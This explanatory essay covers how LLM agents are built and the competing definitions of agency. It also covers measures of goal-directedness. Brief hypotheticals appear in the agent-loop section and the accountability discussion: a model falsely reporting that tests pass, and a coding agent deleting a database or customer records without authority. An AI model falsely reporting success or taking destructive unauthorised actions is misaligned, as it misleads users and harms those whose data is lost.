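# Are large language model agents real agents? Definitions of agency, and what present failures say about future systems

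## How a language model is made into an agent

A large language model agent, or LLM agent, is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and ordinary software carries them out and returns the results to the model. Companies use these programs to write code and handle customer support. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) points out that AI researchers have long used the word "agent" for anything that perceives an environment and acts in it. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes three generations of agents. The first followed rules that programmers wrote. The second learned by trial and error, usually for one narrow task. The present generation puts a general-purpose language model in control, and people dispute whether the result should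 be called an agent. The term "LLM agent" doesn't settle that dispute, because it only describes how the software is built.

### From predicting text to calling tools

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. When someone uses the model, software converts the input text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and software converts them back into text. The model does nothing else on its own. It cannot open a file, and it keeps no record of the exchange once the output is complete.

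Developers get around the first of these limits with tool calls. The prompt includes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. For example, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a tool called "shell" that takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit, as OpenAI's Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Instead of an ordinary answer, the model can write a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The surrounding software recognises the request, carries it out and puts the output into the next prompt. The model never runs anything itself, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses. Every action therefore passes through other software, which can refuse it.

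The agent loop repeats this exchange. The software sends the prompt to the model, executes whatever call comes back, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model again. The software that runs the loop and supplies tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold or harness, though some writers use the two words for different layers of it. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, starts with a version of about 60 lines. It reports that an agent of the same design resolves up to 74% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in public software projects, which put it only a few points below highly optimised agents. The paper's examples call models from late 2025, and scores have risen since, but the comparison is still informative because the 60 lines contain no knowledge of how to repair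 a program. Most of the skill for this kind of work therefore has to come from the model.

### One small task, turn by turn

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows an agent through a routine job. A user asks it to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. (A test, in programming, is a short program that checks whether another program behaves as it should.)

The first prompt contains standing instructions, the list of tools and the user's sentence. Nothing in it shows which tests fail, or why. The model writes a call to a tool that runs commands, asking for the project's tests. The scaffold runs them and gets three failures, and the report of those failures goes into the prompt. On the second turn the model calls a tool that reads files, once for auth.ts and once for the file of tests, and the contents of both come back. On the third it writes a change to auth.ts, followed by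 a call to run the tests again. The scaffold makes the change and runs the tests, and all three pass. On the fourth turn the model writes a sentence reporting that it has fixed the fault and that the tests pass. This output contains no tool call, so the scaffold ends the loop and hands the sentence to the user. (Anthropic counts each of these round trips as a turn. OpenAI uses "turn" for the whole stretch from the user's message to the final reply.)

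The scaffold ended the loop because of the form of the model's output. It did not check that the tests had passed, so if the model had written the same sentence on the second turn, the loop would have ended there with a false report. Developers can add a cap on spending or on the number of turns. A cap of two tool-using turns would have stopped this run before the repair. Anthropic sets neither cap by default, so a run on an open-ended request like "improve this codebase" can go on for a long time. Developers can also forbid particular calls. The model then receives the refusal as the result of the call, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

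### The same calls in a fixed order

No one scripted the sequence of testing, reading, editing and testing again, though a programmer easily could have. A short script could run the tests, send the model the failures along with both files, save the corrected version it returns, and run the tests again. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines workflows, which include such a script, as systems that follow "predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which the model directs the process and its own use of tools. For the fault in auth.ts, the workflow would make almost the same calls and could well produce the same repair, probably more cheaply. But if the fault were in a third file, the script would have no step to open it. In the agent loop, an error message that mentions the file enters the prompt, and the model's next call can open it. Anthropic recommends agents for problems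 where no one can predict the number of steps, and warns that they cost more and that their errors can compound.

Foster distinguishes software that executes a policy, meaning a mapping from observations to actions, from an agent that generates one. Software that keeps a group of servers in a desired state may run unattended for months, but it applies corrections that a developer chose in advance. An LLM agent works out a course of action after it receives the goal. One could object that the language model is itself a fixed function while it runs, so its policy also existed beforehand. Foster accepts that the function is fixed, but replies that no designer had to list the relevant behaviours or supply a model of the task. That seems right, but it makes the difference one of degree, depending on how much people specified and how early.

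Actual systems are spread along that range. Some of Anthropic's customers reserve "agent" for systems that work independently over long periods, while others use it for workflows. Arunkumar and colleagues see practice shifting towards designs in which developers fix the permitted transitions and the model makes the local decisions. Having a loop is also an easy criterion to meet. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to separate LLM agents from workflows, but acknowledges that chess engines and self-driving cars have such loops as well.

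### The context window and memory

Since the model retains nothing between calls, the scaffold has to supply the history every time. In Codex, Bolin explains, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the total amount of text sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. Running the model uses the most resources, but reusing earlier computation keeps the growth in that use closer to linear. The context window limits how many tokens, input and output together, a model can handle in one call, and a task with hundreds of tool calls may exceed it. Performance suffers before that point. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls the contents of its window less accurately as the number of tokens grows. All models show the effect, some more mildly than others.

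Scaffolds handle this in several ways. Compaction replaces the older part of the history with a summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, continues from the summary and the five files it opened most recently. A summary can lose an instruction that the user gave at the start, so Anthropic advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that the scaffold inserts into every request. An agent can also write notes to a file and read them later. An agent playing the video game Pokémon kept tallies over thousands of steps and maps of the places it had explored, and used them to continue after each context reset. Finally, the main agent can start a sub-agent, a second loop with an empty history, which works on part of the job and returns only a summary, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

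Arunkumar and colleagues write the whole cycle as equations. In slightly simplified form:

$$M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1})$$

$$Z_t \sim P_\theta(Z_t \mid M_t, O_t), \qquad A_t \sim \pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t, M_t)$$

Here $O_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $M_t$ the memory, $Z_t$ the reasoning that the model writes before it acts, $A_t$ the action, and $E_t$ the feedback from the environment. The function $\mu$ updates the memory. $\theta$ is the language model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and it has no subscript $t$ because they don't change during the task. Anything the agent learns during a task is in $M$, which the scaffold stores and feeds back to the model, so deleting the notes and history erases it.

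### Training models to act

Before release, developers adjust the model's parameters through reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. They run the model in a loop on a task, score the outcome, and change the parameters so that the outputs from high-scoring attempts become more likely. This trains the model on the consequences of its own commands, which are missing when it has only learned to predict text, even if that text includes many descriptions of people repairing programs.

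*Self-Credit* (2026) sets out how this works under a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes $G$ attempts at the same task, and attempt $j$ receives a single reward $R^j$. GRPO in its standard form then measures each attempt against its group:

$$\hat{A}^j = \frac{R^j - \text{mean}(R^1,\dots,R^G)}{\text{std}(R^1,\dots,R^G)}$$

The training step applies this one number to every token the model wrote during the attempt, so it reinforces a foolish step in a successful attempt as much as a clever one. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on a family of NVIDIA models, describes training in which each attempt deals with one reported software fault inside a scaffold, and the reward depends on whether the code compiles and passes its tests. Each batch contains 16 faults, with 64 attempts at each.

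Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested what such training adds by placing a small model with four billion parameters in identical situations before and after training and comparing the quality of its next action. The trained version chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations on a programming task and 42.8% in a simple grid game, slightly below the 50% that would mean no improvement. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the comparison, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Continuing from such mistakes, the trained version completed the programming task 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the original, and the game 51.3% of the time, against 38.6%. Its advantage shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when the researchers allowed only a few turns.

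In this experiment, training mostly improved the model's ability to recover from errors and persist over many steps, and did little to improve individual steps. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that rewards only whole attempts. The model is very small by the standards of late 2026 and the tasks are simple, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to commercial systems.

Training also fits a model to particular scaffolds. Anthropic has optimised its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with certain tool formats, and reports that the models use those tools more reliably than equivalent tools designed by customers. This makes it harder to say how much of an agent's competence comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

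### Model, system or run

Writers use "agent" to mean the trained model, the model together with its scaffold, or a single run from the first prompt to the final answer. According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), a language model becomes an agent through tool calling. *Context Engineering* (2026) rejects that description and treats the model as a component that developers can replace while the agent, with its tools, memory and policies, persists. *Agentic Large Language Models*, the textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), agrees with *Context Engineering* and gives the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness".

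Whether LLM agents have memory depends on whether "agent" means the model or the larger system. The model has no memory of the tasks it has worked on, whereas a system with a notes file has that memory for as long as the file exists. The number of agents also depends on whether we count models or runs, since one model can serve many runs at the same time. Anthropic's software lets a user fork a run into two that share a past and then continue separately. A Codex user can change the model in the middle of a conversation, so a single run can use two models. People who disagree about whether LLM agents have a lasting identity may therefore be talking about different objects. Some people also hold that real agency must not depend on a scaffold at all, and for them only the model could qualify.

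The choice also affects what counts as evidence. The top entries on the original SWE-bench leaderboard use very different scaffolds, so their scores measure whole systems. To compare models, the benchmark's developers added a leaderboard on which every model runs in the same minimal scaffold. Researchers also sometimes ask a bare model what it would do in some situation and use the answer to predict how an agent built on that model will behave. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that no one has justified this step, partly because a model inside a scaffold receives far longer and more complex input, though it concedes that its own evidence is preliminary. Individual failures also need careful interpretation, because a second run with nothing changed may succeed. *Inference after coding agents* separates the model, scaffold, tools and settings from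 the prompt and files, and both from the randomness of a particular run.

From here on, "LLM agent" means a model and its scaffold running together in a loop, since that is the sensible unit for most purposes. It is disputed whether such systems are agents in any stronger sense than a chess engine is. It is also disputed whether their failures are evidence that true agents will not arrive, or only evidence about the particular model, scaffold and run.

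## What counts as an agent

Researchers were arguing over the word "agent" long before language models existed. In the mid-1990s the computer scientist Carl Hewitt remarked that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who work on agents, just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses other AI researchers. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, repeated the remark and warned that "agent" could become a "noise" term, used so loosely that it confuses the field. The word already had commercial appeal, and a consultancy they mention had forecast that the agent industry would be worth about $3.5 billion by 2000.

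Definitions range from one that a thermostat satisfies to one that, in its author's own judgement, no software satisfied in 2025.

### Anything that perceives and acts

The least demanding definition in wide use comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which are the parts that carry out actions, such as a robot's wheels. Russell and Norvig kept the definition broad because they wanted "a tool for analyzing systems" rather than a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. The definition is useful for both a robot and a spam filter because an engineer who applies it has to work out what the system can observe and what it can do.

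Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, objected that defining an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it makes every program an agent. If the environment is whatever supplies the input and receives the output, then reading a file counts as perceiving and printing a page counts as acting. They compared ten definitions from the time and asked of several whether an ordinary payroll program would qualify. They also suspected that each definition had grown out of the examples its author had in mind, and admitted that this was true of their own.

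Under their definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time. It acts to further "its own agenda", and its actions affect what it senses later. The payroll program fails on two counts. Its output doesn't normally affect its later input, since printing this month's payslips doesn't change the hours people work next month. It also runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker run on a finished document fails in the same way, but one that corrects mistakes as the writer types might well be an agent, even though the task is the same.

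The phrase "its own agenda" is weaker than it sounds, because Franklin and Graesser include goals that a designer built in. Thermostats and bacteria therefore both qualify as agents, which they accepted in order to have a definition. They also made agency depend on surroundings, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in the dark. They considered the resulting class too large to be very useful and expected researchers to narrow it by adding properties such as learning or planning.

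### Initiative and mental terms

Wooldridge and Jennings described a "weak" notion of agency that most researchers of the time could accept. Under this notion, an agent has four properties. It works without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state (autonomy). It communicates with other agents, and possibly with people (social ability). It responds in good time to changes around it (reactivity). It also takes the initiative in pursuit of goals (pro-activeness). A thermostat is not pro-active, because it only responds to the temperature.

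One of their examples closely resembles a present-day coding agent. The "softbot", which Oren Etzioni and colleagues described in 1994, acted by issuing Unix commands such as "mv", which moves a file, and sensed its surroundings with others such as "ls", which lists the contents of a folder. A coding agent with a shell tool does the same. The main difference is that the softbot chose its commands with a conventional planning program, while a coding agent uses a language model.

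The "stronger" notion adds that people design or describe the system in terms they normally apply to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation. But one can describe almost anything that way. Wooldridge and Jennings cite the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which one can coherently treat as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description doesn't help, because we understand the switch well enough to have a simpler, mechanical explanation. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires mental terms. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a thing's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

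An LLM agent seems to do well by this standard. "It opened the test file to find out why the tests were failing" is short and helps an observer predict the next step. An account of the same action in terms of the model's billions of parameters would be unusable. But the standard depends on what the observer knows. Wooldridge and Jennings note that the more we understand a system, the less we need this kind of explanation. If researchers found a short mechanical account of how the model picks its next command, the system would stop being an agent in the stronger sense, even though nothing about it had changed. This is a reason to use formal measures of goal pursuit, which don't depend on what an observer finds convenient.

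### Which part of the software decides what happens next

People who build products with language models mostly ask a narrower question, which is whether fixed code or the model determines the order of a program's steps. Anthropic calls the first kind of system a workflow and the second an agent. It makes this distinction because developers have to choose between the predictability of fixed code and the flexibility of a model that directs itself. Anthropic calls both kinds "agentic systems", so the term includes workflows even though they are not agents.

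On this account, a system can run in a loop without being an agent. Anthropic's examples of workflows include a loop in which one model call drafts an answer and another criticises it. Another example is routing, in which a model sorts incoming requests, such as refunds or technical problems, and code sends each one down the matching path. The line between workflows and agents is harder to defend for a third example, in which a central model breaks a job into subtasks and hands them to other models, because no programmer listed those subtasks in advance.

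LangChain, a company that sells tools for building such systems, uses a broader definition. Its *What is an agent?* defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide the control flow of an application, meaning which steps run and in what order. A program therefore counts as an agent even if the model only chooses between two paths. LangChain concedes that most people expect something more advanced and human-like. It adopts the AI researcher Andrew Ng's suggestion that people stop arguing over which systems are true agents and accept that systems can be "agentic" to different degrees.

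In *What is an AI agent?*, Ou (2026) keeps LangChain's definition and sets out six levels based on who makes three decisions: what each step outputs, which step comes next, and which steps are available at all. The lowest level is ordinary code, in which programmers decide everything. The next two are a single model call and a chain of calls, in which the model decides only the outputs. In a router, the model also picks the next step, and in what LangChain calls a state machine, it can do so repeatedly until it chooses to finish. At the highest level, the system builds its own tools and remembers them, as Voyager did when it learned skills in the video game Minecraft and reused them in later runs. Ou compares the scale to the numbered levels for self-driving cars, which describe how much a car drives itself without settling whether it is "really" self-driving.

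The scale is helpful for describing a product because it identifies particular decisions that someone can check. A coding agent with a shell would normally count as a state machine, but it can also write a script and save it for later, which moves it towards the top of the scale. LangChain argues in its original post that the more agentic a system is, the more its developers will need frameworks and monitoring tools of the kind LangChain sells. The company therefore has an interest in calling many products agentic to some degree, though that doesn't make the scale wrong.

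The shortest of the engineering definitions comes from the software developer Simon Willison, who had avoided the word "agent" for years and had collected 211 definitions of it from people on Twitter. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He adopted it because jargon is only useful if people mean the same thing by it, and by September 2025 most people who built these systems seemed to mean this.

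The phrase "to achieve a goal" means that the loop has a stopping condition. Willison considered adding that a user sets the goal, but left it out because in some products one model sets goals for another. The definition also doesn't mention memory. The record of earlier steps serves as short-term memory, and developers can provide long-term memory as another tool.

The word "goal" adds very little to this definition, since the loop ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not it has reached the goal. Willison himself writes that humans can form their own goals and intentions while AI agents "can do nothing of the sort". Someone can therefore agree that a piece of software is an agent in this sense but deny that it has agency.

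### Something like an employee

In the October 2025 podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that one should think of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern". The test is whether an employer would prefer to give the work to a system such as Claude or Codex. Karpathy said that employers would not yet do so, because the systems weren't intelligent enough, were poor at operating a computer, and couldn't handle enough kinds of input besides text. They also lacked continual learning, so one could not tell them something and expect them to remember it. Moments earlier, though, Karpathy had called Claude and Codex "very early agents" and said he used them daily. His employee standard therefore described a finished agent, and he was willing to use the word for systems that fell short of it.

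The day after Willison accepted 2025 as the year of agents, he noticed an interview in which Karpathy spoke of a "decade of agents". Willison (2025) concluded that they were using different definitions. Karpathy meant agents that learn continually and replace human staff, which were not going to arrive in 2025. Willison meant agents that run tools in a loop, and coding agents that did this very well had already arrived. Both claims were reasonable, and the disagreement was mostly about the meaning of "agent".

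Karpathy's definition differs from the engineering ones because it concerns performance. A system that fails his test could pass it if developers replaced the model with a better one and left the scaffold unchanged. The result also depends on the job, since a system might be a satisfactory junior programmer but a poor office manager, and the definition doesn't specify how many jobs it would have to do. The employee standard is vague, but it is closer than the others to what businesses and economists want to know.

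Willison dislikes definitions based on replacing staff because human employees can take responsibility for their actions and learn from their mistakes, whereas putting software on a performance improvement plan makes no sense. Better memory might let software learn from its mistakes. It is much less clear that any improvement in a model would make it accountable, because accountability depends on how other people and the law treat it. Karpathy's list, by contrast, contains only engineering problems, which he described as difficult but tractable.

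### Minimum requirements and degrees

Several researchers have tried to define agency by combining a minimum requirement with a scale above it. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that using the term loosely does practical harm. Two papers at the same AI conference had "agents" in their titles, but one was about a hierarchy of language models that made medical decisions, and the other was about programs that learned games like hide and seek by trial and error. Competing benchmarks for "agents" measure different things, so their results are hard to compare. Bent also worries that policymakers will write rules around whichever definition they find.

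Bent's lower limit has three requirements:

- The system's actions must change its environment in a lasting way that others can observe.
- It must pursue objectives through planning and action over several steps, adapting as conditions change. The objectives may come from outside.
- It must keep a representation of its environment, update it, and retain it between interactions.

Systems that meet all three receive a grade of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner gets a threshold grade for interaction and goals because it has simple sensors and a single objective. It is intermediate on coherence, because it stores maps and its cleaning history, and on autonomy, because it copes with obstacles and returns to its charger by itself. An assistant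 built on a language model that manages a user's calendar and travel is intermediate on everything except learning, where it gets a threshold grade.

These profiles are more informative than a single verdict, but Bent doesn't apply the lower limit consistently. Static expert systems, which answer questions from a fixed set of rules, fail to qualify as agents partly because they cannot learn. But learning isn't one of the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner counts as an agent although it cannot learn either. Language models with tools are an "edge case" whose status depends on how developers have built the particular system. This is sensible because a scaffold can either keep or discard the record of earlier work. It also means that nobody can classify an LLM agent from a description of its general design.

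Foster offers a decomposition in place of a checklist. An agent is a combination of four things:

$$(G, \Pi, M, E)$$

$G$ is the goal specification, which may be incomplete and may change. $\Pi$ is the policy generator, which works out courses of action while the system runs. $M$ is memory that persists across interactions and influences later behaviour. $E$ is the interface to the environment, meaning the available actions and observations. In the repair of auth.ts, $G$ was the user's request to fix the tests, $\Pi$ was the language model choosing each call, $M$ was the growing history and any saved notes, and $E$ was the tools and their results.

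The definition depends mostly on $\Pi$. Foster describes a continuum from fixed procedures, through policies with adjustable settings and programs that plan, to open-ended policy generation, and reserves "agent" for the last of these. Planning alone isn't enough. About 25 years ago the Remote Agent, a program that controlled a spacecraft, could already make its own plans in response to goals and changing conditions. But classical planners like this rely on a model in which engineers have specified the possible states and the effects of every action. An LLM agent often has to find out while acting what a tool does, which observations matter and whether it can undo a step.

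Foster's definition is therefore stricter than Bent's and would probably exclude the vacuum cleaner, whose manufacturer chose its responses in advance. Foster presents it as a conceptual decomposition and leaves some important matters open, including when a goal counts as satisfied. The definition also doesn't cover permission, because Foster treats authority as a relationship between an agent and the person it acts for. An agent may be able to delete a database without having the authority to do so.

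### Singapore's definition

Governments need to know which systems their guidance covers. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and published a revised version in May. Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed articles in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* and knew of no other formal framework devoted to agentic AI.

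The framework, as Raji and Bashir quote it, defines agentic AI as systems that use AI agents to plan and reach stated objectives in several steps. This would be circular without a definition of "agent", which the framework does not give. It states that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent" and then lists common features. Agents usually have "some degree of independent planning and action taking", such as searching the web or creating files, over several steps towards a user-defined goal.

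Words like "usually" and "some degree" would seriously weaken a law that imposed penalties, since a company could argue that its product fell outside the definition. They matter less in guidance that organisations can adapt, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes the framework as a living document and asks for case studies. The reference to a user's goal is more questionable because, read strictly, it would exclude a sub-agent that takes its goal from another model. That case led Willison to omit the phrase.

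### Nine definitions and four systems

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same four systems. The first is a thermostat that turns a heater on and off around a set temperature. The second is a chatbot that answers one question, with no tools and no stored history. The third is a fixed workflow, the script for repairing auth.ts, which calls the model once between two runs of the tests. The fourth is a coding agent that does the same repair but chooses each call itself. Some of the verdicts below come directly from the sources. For example, Franklin and Graesser accept the thermostat, and Bent rules out simple chatbots. The other verdicts follow from the definitions' wording, with some room for argument.

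| Definition | Thermostat | Chatbot answering one question | Fixed workflow | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig: perceives and acts | Yes | Yes, if reading and answering count | Yes | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser: acts over time and affects what it senses later | Yes | No, it answers once and stops | Doubtful: it senses the result of its edit, but runs once | Yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | No, it only reacts | No, it only responds | No, it takes no initiative | Yes, within a task that a user starts |
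| Anthropic: the model directs the process | No | No | No | Yes |
| LangChain: the model decides control flow | No | No | No, but one branch chosen by the model would be enough | Yes |
| Willison: a model runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal | No | No | No, the script runs the tools | Yes |
| Bent: three minimum requirements | No, it doesn't plan | No | Probably not, its plan cannot adapt | Yes, if it retains state between interactions |
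| Foster: goal, policy generator, memory, environment | No, its policy is fixed | No, it has no memory | No, its policy is fixed | Yes |
| Karpathy: like an employee | No | No | No | Not in October 2025 |

The thermostat meets the two broadest definitions and fails the rest. Anthropic, LangChain and Willison were defining products built on language models, so their definitions exclude a thermostat, which doesn't contain one. Without that restriction, Willison's definition would arguably include the thermostat, since it repeatedly uses a heater to reach a temperature. Anthropic's would still exclude it because a designer fixed the thermostat's responses.

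The fixed workflow is the easiest case to reclassify. If a programmer adds a branch and lets the model choose which way to go, the workflow becomes an agent under LangChain's definition but remains a workflow under Anthropic's. If the programmer also lets the model request other files and keep running the tests until it decides to stop, it is an agent under all three engineering definitions. These changes might take a few dozen lines of code. They can matter a great deal in practice, but they are small changes to the software if "agent" is meant to mark a deep difference between kinds of thing.

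The coding agent meets every standard except the employee standard. People who accept this and still say it isn't a real agent must have another requirement in mind. They may require a level of competence, as Karpathy did, or goals that come from within the agent. None of the nine definitions clearly requires goals to come from within. Franklin and Graesser accept goals that a designer built in, and Bent accepts goals from outside.

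The table also helps clarify the complaint that vendors misuse the word "agent". Ou observes that vendors use it for chatbots, and Willison calls OpenAI the biggest source of confusion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described agents as AI systems that "can do work for you independently". The company launched ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser, and also offers developers an Agents SDK, a set of programming tools that fits the "tools in a loop" definition much better. These uses overlap, since a model that operates a browser is running a tool in a loop, but a customer who hears Altman's description might reasonably expect something closer to an employee.

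The complaint that a product isn't really an agent is fair when the product only answers questions, because it meets only Russell and Norvig's definition, which they never meant for sorting products. The complaint is weaker for a customer-support system that can look up an order and issue a refund, even if the seller calls it a chatbot. It is weaker still for a workflow in which a model picks the path, since the seller can point to LangChain's definition. Buyers would learn more by asking which decisions the model makes and which actions it can take.

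### The objection that people attribute agency

All of these definitions treat agency as something a system has, fully or partly. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, argue that this is a mistake. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they hold that agency is a status that people give to one another, and sometimes to things, in particular situations. They quote the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". On this view, it makes no sense to say that AI systems are becoming more agentic, and researchers should instead study when and why people start to treat a system as an agent.

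Timaite and Castelle cite an experiment in which some people who had talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not. They also cite languages such as Samoan, whose grammar can give clues to whether a speaker regards someone as the agent of an event. Following the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, they divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose, and foresee how others will react. Accountability covers the praise, blame, rights and duties that go with an action. All six definitions from the 1990s that Timaite and Castelle checked included some control over behaviour, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any part of accountability.

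Observers who disagree about whether a system is an agent can still measure its behavior. They can count how many steps a model chose for itself, or how often it finished a job after something went wrong, and the count doesn't depend on whether they think of the system as an agent. Some older definitions also allowed for the observer's judgment. Russell and Norvig wrote of what one "can" view as perceiving and acting, and for Wooldridge and Jennings the stronger notion depends on which description is simplest. Bent avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical and social meaning, and uses "agenticness" for the properties on the scale.

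The objection is much stronger for accountability. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's records. Engineers can learn from its logs which command did the damage and which model wrote it, but they can't determine by inspecting the software whether the user, the company that built the scaffold or the company that trained the model should answer for the loss. Timaite and Castelle warn that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that their systems are agents, because blame may then fall on an opaque neural network instead of the people who made it. This incentive doesn't by itself show that companies have escaped blame in this way. People can also call a system an agent without shifting responsibility to it. Willison uses the word freely and still insists that only humans can be held to account.

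## Whether language model agents pursue goals

A user who asks a coding agent to fix failing tests has specified a goal, but the agent may not be pursuing it. To find out whether it is, an observer needs to know how a system with that goal would behave differently from one without it.

### Agents and devices

Dennett's intentional stance credits a system with goals when this helps to predict it, while his competing physical stance relies on the system's construction and the laws of physics. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, adapt three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, which a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. For the network that chooses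 moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win" is a short description that predicts a good deal, while the network itself is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. The network plays well even without searching through future moves, so the intentional stance can be useful even for a system that only reacts to its input. This matters for language models, which are also fixed functions while they run.

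Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. A triangle moves around a small maze that contains four coloured balloons. One set of explanations treats it as a device, which looks up each move in a fixed table according to its last move and the contents of the cell ahead. The other treats it as an agent that is heading for one of the balloons and usually, though not always, makes a best move. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

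$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{path})=\frac{P(\text{path}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{path}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{path}\mid\text{device})}$$

Each probability on the right is an average over all the goals, or all the tables, that the observer allows for. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was overwhelmingly favored. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation made its path about 940 times as likely as the device explanation did. A path to the blue balloon that took 66 steps, where 36 would have been enough, was still judged to be an agent's because that balloon was hard to reach and no simple table led there. When the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, a table explained its path much better than the agent explanation did, even though the triangle might seem to want to avoid walls.

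One triangle headed for a balloon and then changed course towards another balloon. Orseau and colleagues' calculation first classed the triangle as a device, but classed it as an agent, on the same path, once the researchers allowed for agents that change goals along the way. The classification therefore depends partly on which goals the observer has thought of. They accept this and call the result a subjective probability.

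### A score in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure of degree, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They suppose that a system is trying to maximise some utility function $U$, which assigns a value to each outcome, with a certain level of success. Many patterns of behaviour would achieve that level. They pick the most random one, so that the resulting model assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its competence. Then they ask how much better this model predicts the system's choices than blind guessing would. For step-by-step decision problems the measure is:

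$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi_{\beta}(D\mid S_D)-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, the sum runs over its decisions $D$, $S_D$ is what it observes before each decision, and $n_D$ is the number of options it has. The policy $\pi_\beta$ is the goal-seeking model, and $\beta$ sets how reliably that model takes the better option. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity it stops making mistakes. For a single decision, the model chooses option $d$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,S_D])$.

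Suppose a mouse stands between two corridors and can see which one has cheese in it. With logarithms to base 2, the score comes out in bits. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the goal-seeking model predicts every move with certainty, which contributes $\log_2 1=0$, while guessing contributes $\log_2 \tfrac12=-1$. The difference is 1 bit, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. If the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time, the best-fitting $\beta$ gives a model that does the same, and the score is:

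$$0.9\log_2 0.9+0.1\log_2 0.1-(-1)\approx 0.53\text{ bits}$$

A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. The score falls quickly with mistakes, and one wrong turn in ten cuts it almost in half. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, which scores about 0.28 bits.

MEG is best read as an amount of evidence. Scores add up over decisions, so ten such choices can supply up to 10 bits, even though the mouse wants the cheese no more than before. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as far from chance, though one can give such cases a minus sign. Easy goals provide less evidence than difficult ones. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid, a policy that reached it perfectly scored lower, because more of the possible policies would have done well.

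Applying the measure to an LLM agent requires choosing which outcomes to look at. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any policy without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would be pointless. For a coding agent, the state of the files or the test results would be more sensible. The target also has to include the instruction, because an agent that repairs tests when asked to repair them and deletes them when asked to delete them would look aimless to someone who recorded only the tests. The calculation also requires running alternative policies in the same environment, and it may become intractable in large environments. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on a grid of 40 squares.

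### Whether models use the abilities they have

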